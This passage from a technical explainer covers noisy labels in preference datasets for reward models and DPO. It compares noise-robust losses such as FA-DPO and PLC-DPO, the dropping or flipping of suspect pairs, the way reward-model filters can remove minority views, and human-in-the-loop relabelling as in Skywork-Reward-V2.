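Real error rates vary from pair to pair. The formula still holds for each pair with its own flip rate, but the apparent gaps are no longer comparable across pairs. A gap of 3 with 30% of labels reversed looks like 0.76, which is smaller than a clean gap of 1. If a pair's flip rate exceeds one half, the apparent order of its two responses reverses.

Flipping 20% of the labels hardly affects the ranking if the errors are spread evenly across the pairs. But if every label is wrong in a recognisable fifth of the pairs, such as those with the longest responses, the model can learn to prefer the worse response in pairs of that kind.

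Errors are also more common on close pairs and ambiguous prompts, where even correct labels carry little information. At a gap of 0.2, you need about 400 labels to show with reasonable confidence that the better response is ahead, or about 2,500 if 30% of the labels are reversed.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, analyse the benefit of clear preferences mathematically. They measure regret, the quality lost by taking the response that the reward model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. Without assumptions about how strongly the best response is preferred to the others, their upper limit on regret is proportional to the cube root of the reward model's squared error. If near-even preferences between the best response and the others are rare, the exponent rises from 1/3 towards 1. Reducing the squared error by a factor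 of 1,000 then lowers the limit by a factor of up to 1,000, instead of 10. Random flips would leave the exponent unchanged, because they bring every preference closer to an even split by the same factor. Noise concentrated on particular prompts could lower the exponent. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect in practice, because its constants are unknown.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested label noise that depends on the pair. They used a small model to give each pair a flip probability, which depended largely on the length of the responses, and flipped the label of every pair whose probability exceeded a threshold. They then trained Pythia 1B with DPO on these pairs. HH Golden is a version of HH-RLHF in which the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the trained model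 ranks as labelled, and the win rate compares its responses with those of the model before DPO.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH Golden: accuracy | HH Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

With 30% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the model lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Shen and colleagues' reward models kept 93% to 95% of their total accuracy on the same dataset with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The models and training methods also differ, so the kind of noise may explain only part of the contrast.

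The table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a model's writing. On HH Golden, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points but win rate by 53 points. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance while the win rate hardly changed. A developer who checks only how accurately the model ranks pairs could miss severe damage, or infer damage when the responses are still good.

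### Losses that trust labels less

DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model contradicts. Several methods keep all the pairs but change these weights. Xu and colleagues give formulas for the weights under other losses. The table shows the weights from these formulas for an assumed flip rate of 20%, leaving out the constant β. A negative weight pushes the model away from the label.

| Loss | Model gives the label a 5% chance | 50% chance | 95% chance |
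|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO (softened labels) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO (corrects the average loss) | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| FA-DPO (uses the flip formula) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Softening treats every label as 80% certain, so training stops raising a label's probability once the model gives it an 80% chance. This limits overconfidence, but a reversed label still pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction when it already ranks the pair correctly. rDPO adjusts the loss so that the effects of random flips cancel out over many pairs, but each wrong label pushes the model even harder. Both methods treat doubtful and reliable labels the same way.

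FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues' method, estimates a flip rate for each pair. If the model's preference strongly contradicts the label, the flip formula treats a labeling error as the most likely explanation, and the update shrinks almost to zero. If the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, the update reverses direction. The method kept accuracy between 67% and 71% on UltraFeedback and at 98% or more on HH Golden at every injected flip rate.

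However, Xu and colleagues gave the estimator only length features in these tests, and length also largely determined the flips. In real data, nobody can be sure which feature the errors depend on. On UltraFeedback without injected flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68% to 73% but left the win rate unchanged.

PLC-DPO instead uses the model being trained to compute each pair's DPO margin, which it compares with a running average. It treats each label as a mixture of three possibilities: correct, reversed or a tie. If the margin is well above average, the method mostly follows the label, and if it is well below, it mostly reverses it. Near the average, it gives more weight to a tie, which pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and corrections apply mainly where one possibility clearly dominates.

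With 30% of labels flipped, the PLC-DPO model won 62% of the Vicuna comparisons described above, while the next best method won 57%. Vicuna is a favourable benchmark for this model, though. Without injected flips, it won 67% on Vicuna but only 43% on MT-Bench. A larger model won 77% on Vicuna when a reward model was the judge and 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was.

PLC-DPO is also imprecise at identifying which labels are wrong. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of labels, 26.5% of the total weight went to reversing labels. Some of the excess may reflect errors already in the data, but comparing each margin with the average also makes some correct labels look suspicious. With 20% flipped, a flipped pair got a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time. If the model can't yet do a sum, its margin on a correctly labelled pair may be low, and PLC-DPO may train it towards the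 wrong answer. Starting with ordinary DPO reduces this risk but can't correct errors that the model and its reference copy share.

### Dropping or flipping suspect pairs

A developer can also clean the data before training. Suppose a detector marks a group of pairs in which a share q of the labels is wrong. Flipping every label in the group leaves a share 1 − q wrong. If q is 60%, 40% of the labels are still wrong after flipping, and by the flip formula the group carries only a fifth of the signal of clean labels. Dropping the group therefore loses little, and it avoids the harm that flipping would do if q is actually below one half.

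*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Llama 3 8B was trained on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. Each trained model's responses were scored by a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows average scores for methods that drop or flip labels contradicted by GPT-4o or by a committee of six reward models.

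| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o contradicts the label: drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o contradicts the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of the six contradict it: drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the six contradict it: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
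| All six contradict it: drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six contradict it: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Dropping pairs did better than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons across all methods that tried both. This may be partly because flipping a label also makes the model imitate a previously rejected response during the imitation step.

Dropping pairs by majority vote was the only treatment in the table that raised the score on all four datasets. With four other base models, it raised the score every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

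Wrong labels can't fully explain these gains. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping only the pairs whose labels all six models contradicted halved the score, while dropping those and the pairs that most of the models contradicted raised it by a third. Either the results vary a lot between training runs, or the pairs on which the models were divided caused most of the harm.

Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had marked and found that many had poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests for product descriptions without any product data. Dropping such a pair removes the bad prompt, which flipping the label would leave in place. But people can also disagree about which response to a greeting is better.

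Yeh and Li recommend dropping 20% to 30% of the data, but on UltraFeedback, dropping 10% to 40% of pairs by the gap between reward scores always lowered the average reward, and dropping more lowered it further. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't tell how many good pairs each method removed. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, studies that select pairs with outside models rarely check whether each selected pair helps.

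Pan and colleagues drop labels that contradict those of similar examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets with the smallest total mismatch. It matches labelled responses with the reward model's predictions, and the mismatch is large if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. The method has to match only a set share of the data, so each update leaves out the examples with the largest mismatch.

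The method was tested on single-response ratings with injected errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its predictions explained 77% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with 64% for ordinary training and 75% for the best competing method. Training Qwen2.5 7B with the resulting reward model raised its score on HarmBench, a safety test, only slightly, from 0.727 to 0.745.

The best share of pairs to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, but developers seldom know that rate. Published estimates of it for HH-RLHF range from a few per cent to almost 40%. Pan and colleagues also note that the method may fail if errors follow a consistent pattern, a weakness it shares with Cleanlab.

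### What a reward-model filter deletes

Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and a reward model ranks 15% of all pairs incorrectly, independently of the labelling errors. Dropping every pair where the model disagrees with the label removes 18.5% of the data. The share of wrong labels falls from 5% to about 1%, but 77% of the dropped pairs had correct labels. The model ranked those pairs incorrectly, so it could have learned the most from them. A filter like this can improve average label accuracy while removing most of the pairs on difficult mathematics or unfamiliar subjects.

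Filtering labels by agreement with a reward model also removes minority views. Suppose 70% of people prefer a blunt reply to some kind of question and 30% prefer a gentle one. A reward model trained on their labels will favour the blunt reply, so the filter will drop every label from the 30% and the remaining data will look unanimous. Even when labellers share the same values, filtering makes the gaps between responses look too large, whereas random flips make them look too small. At a gap of 1, attentive labellers pick the worse response 27% of the time, and removing those labels makes a modest advantage look like a certainty.

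### Using people where the model fails

Suspect pairs can be relabelled instead of automatically deleted, but this costs more and helps little when the two responses are of similar quality. At a gap of 0.2, a majority of five people picks the better response only 59% of the time, compared with 55% for one person. Relabelling helps most with slips and factual errors, which a careful labeller can recognise.

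A small set of trusted labels can also help find errors in a large dataset. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* detects and corrects wrong labels using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Before preference training, the difference in perplexity between two responses doesn't separate right labels from wrong ones. The method therefore first trains a model on clean pairs, then adds the labels that most clearly agree with this model and repeats the process.

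Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human labels with automatic filtering on a much larger scale. They began with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators labelled pairs under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code, but they could not let a model make the decision.

The researchers trained a reward model on labels from LLMs and tested it against human labels. For each pair it ranked wrongly, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. For pairs it ranked correctly, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was. Several LLMs then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs. This procedure used the reward model's errors to choose which pairs to label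 next, whereas a filter would have deleted the pairs it got wrong.

In the second stage, reward models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help. A pair stayed without another check if the best reward model from the first stage confidently agreed with its existing label. Wrong labels can therefore remain in the data when they reflect a bias that the reward model shares.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, based on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues trained their model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They also found that all the versions of an earlier Gemma 2 27B reward model with modified losses scored lower than the original, though they caution that this covers only one series of models.

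The new models are also built on newer base models and trained on far more data than their predecessors, so the benchmark averages alone don't show how much the cleaning contributed. Liu and colleagues report that, in separate tests, both scale and curation contributed to the gains. Benchmarks with one correct answer per comparison can't show whether the cleaning removed minority views. In the first stage, LLMs also recorded how controversial each pair was. If developers did the same for all 40 million pairs, they could check whether the filter removes controversial pairs more often than others.
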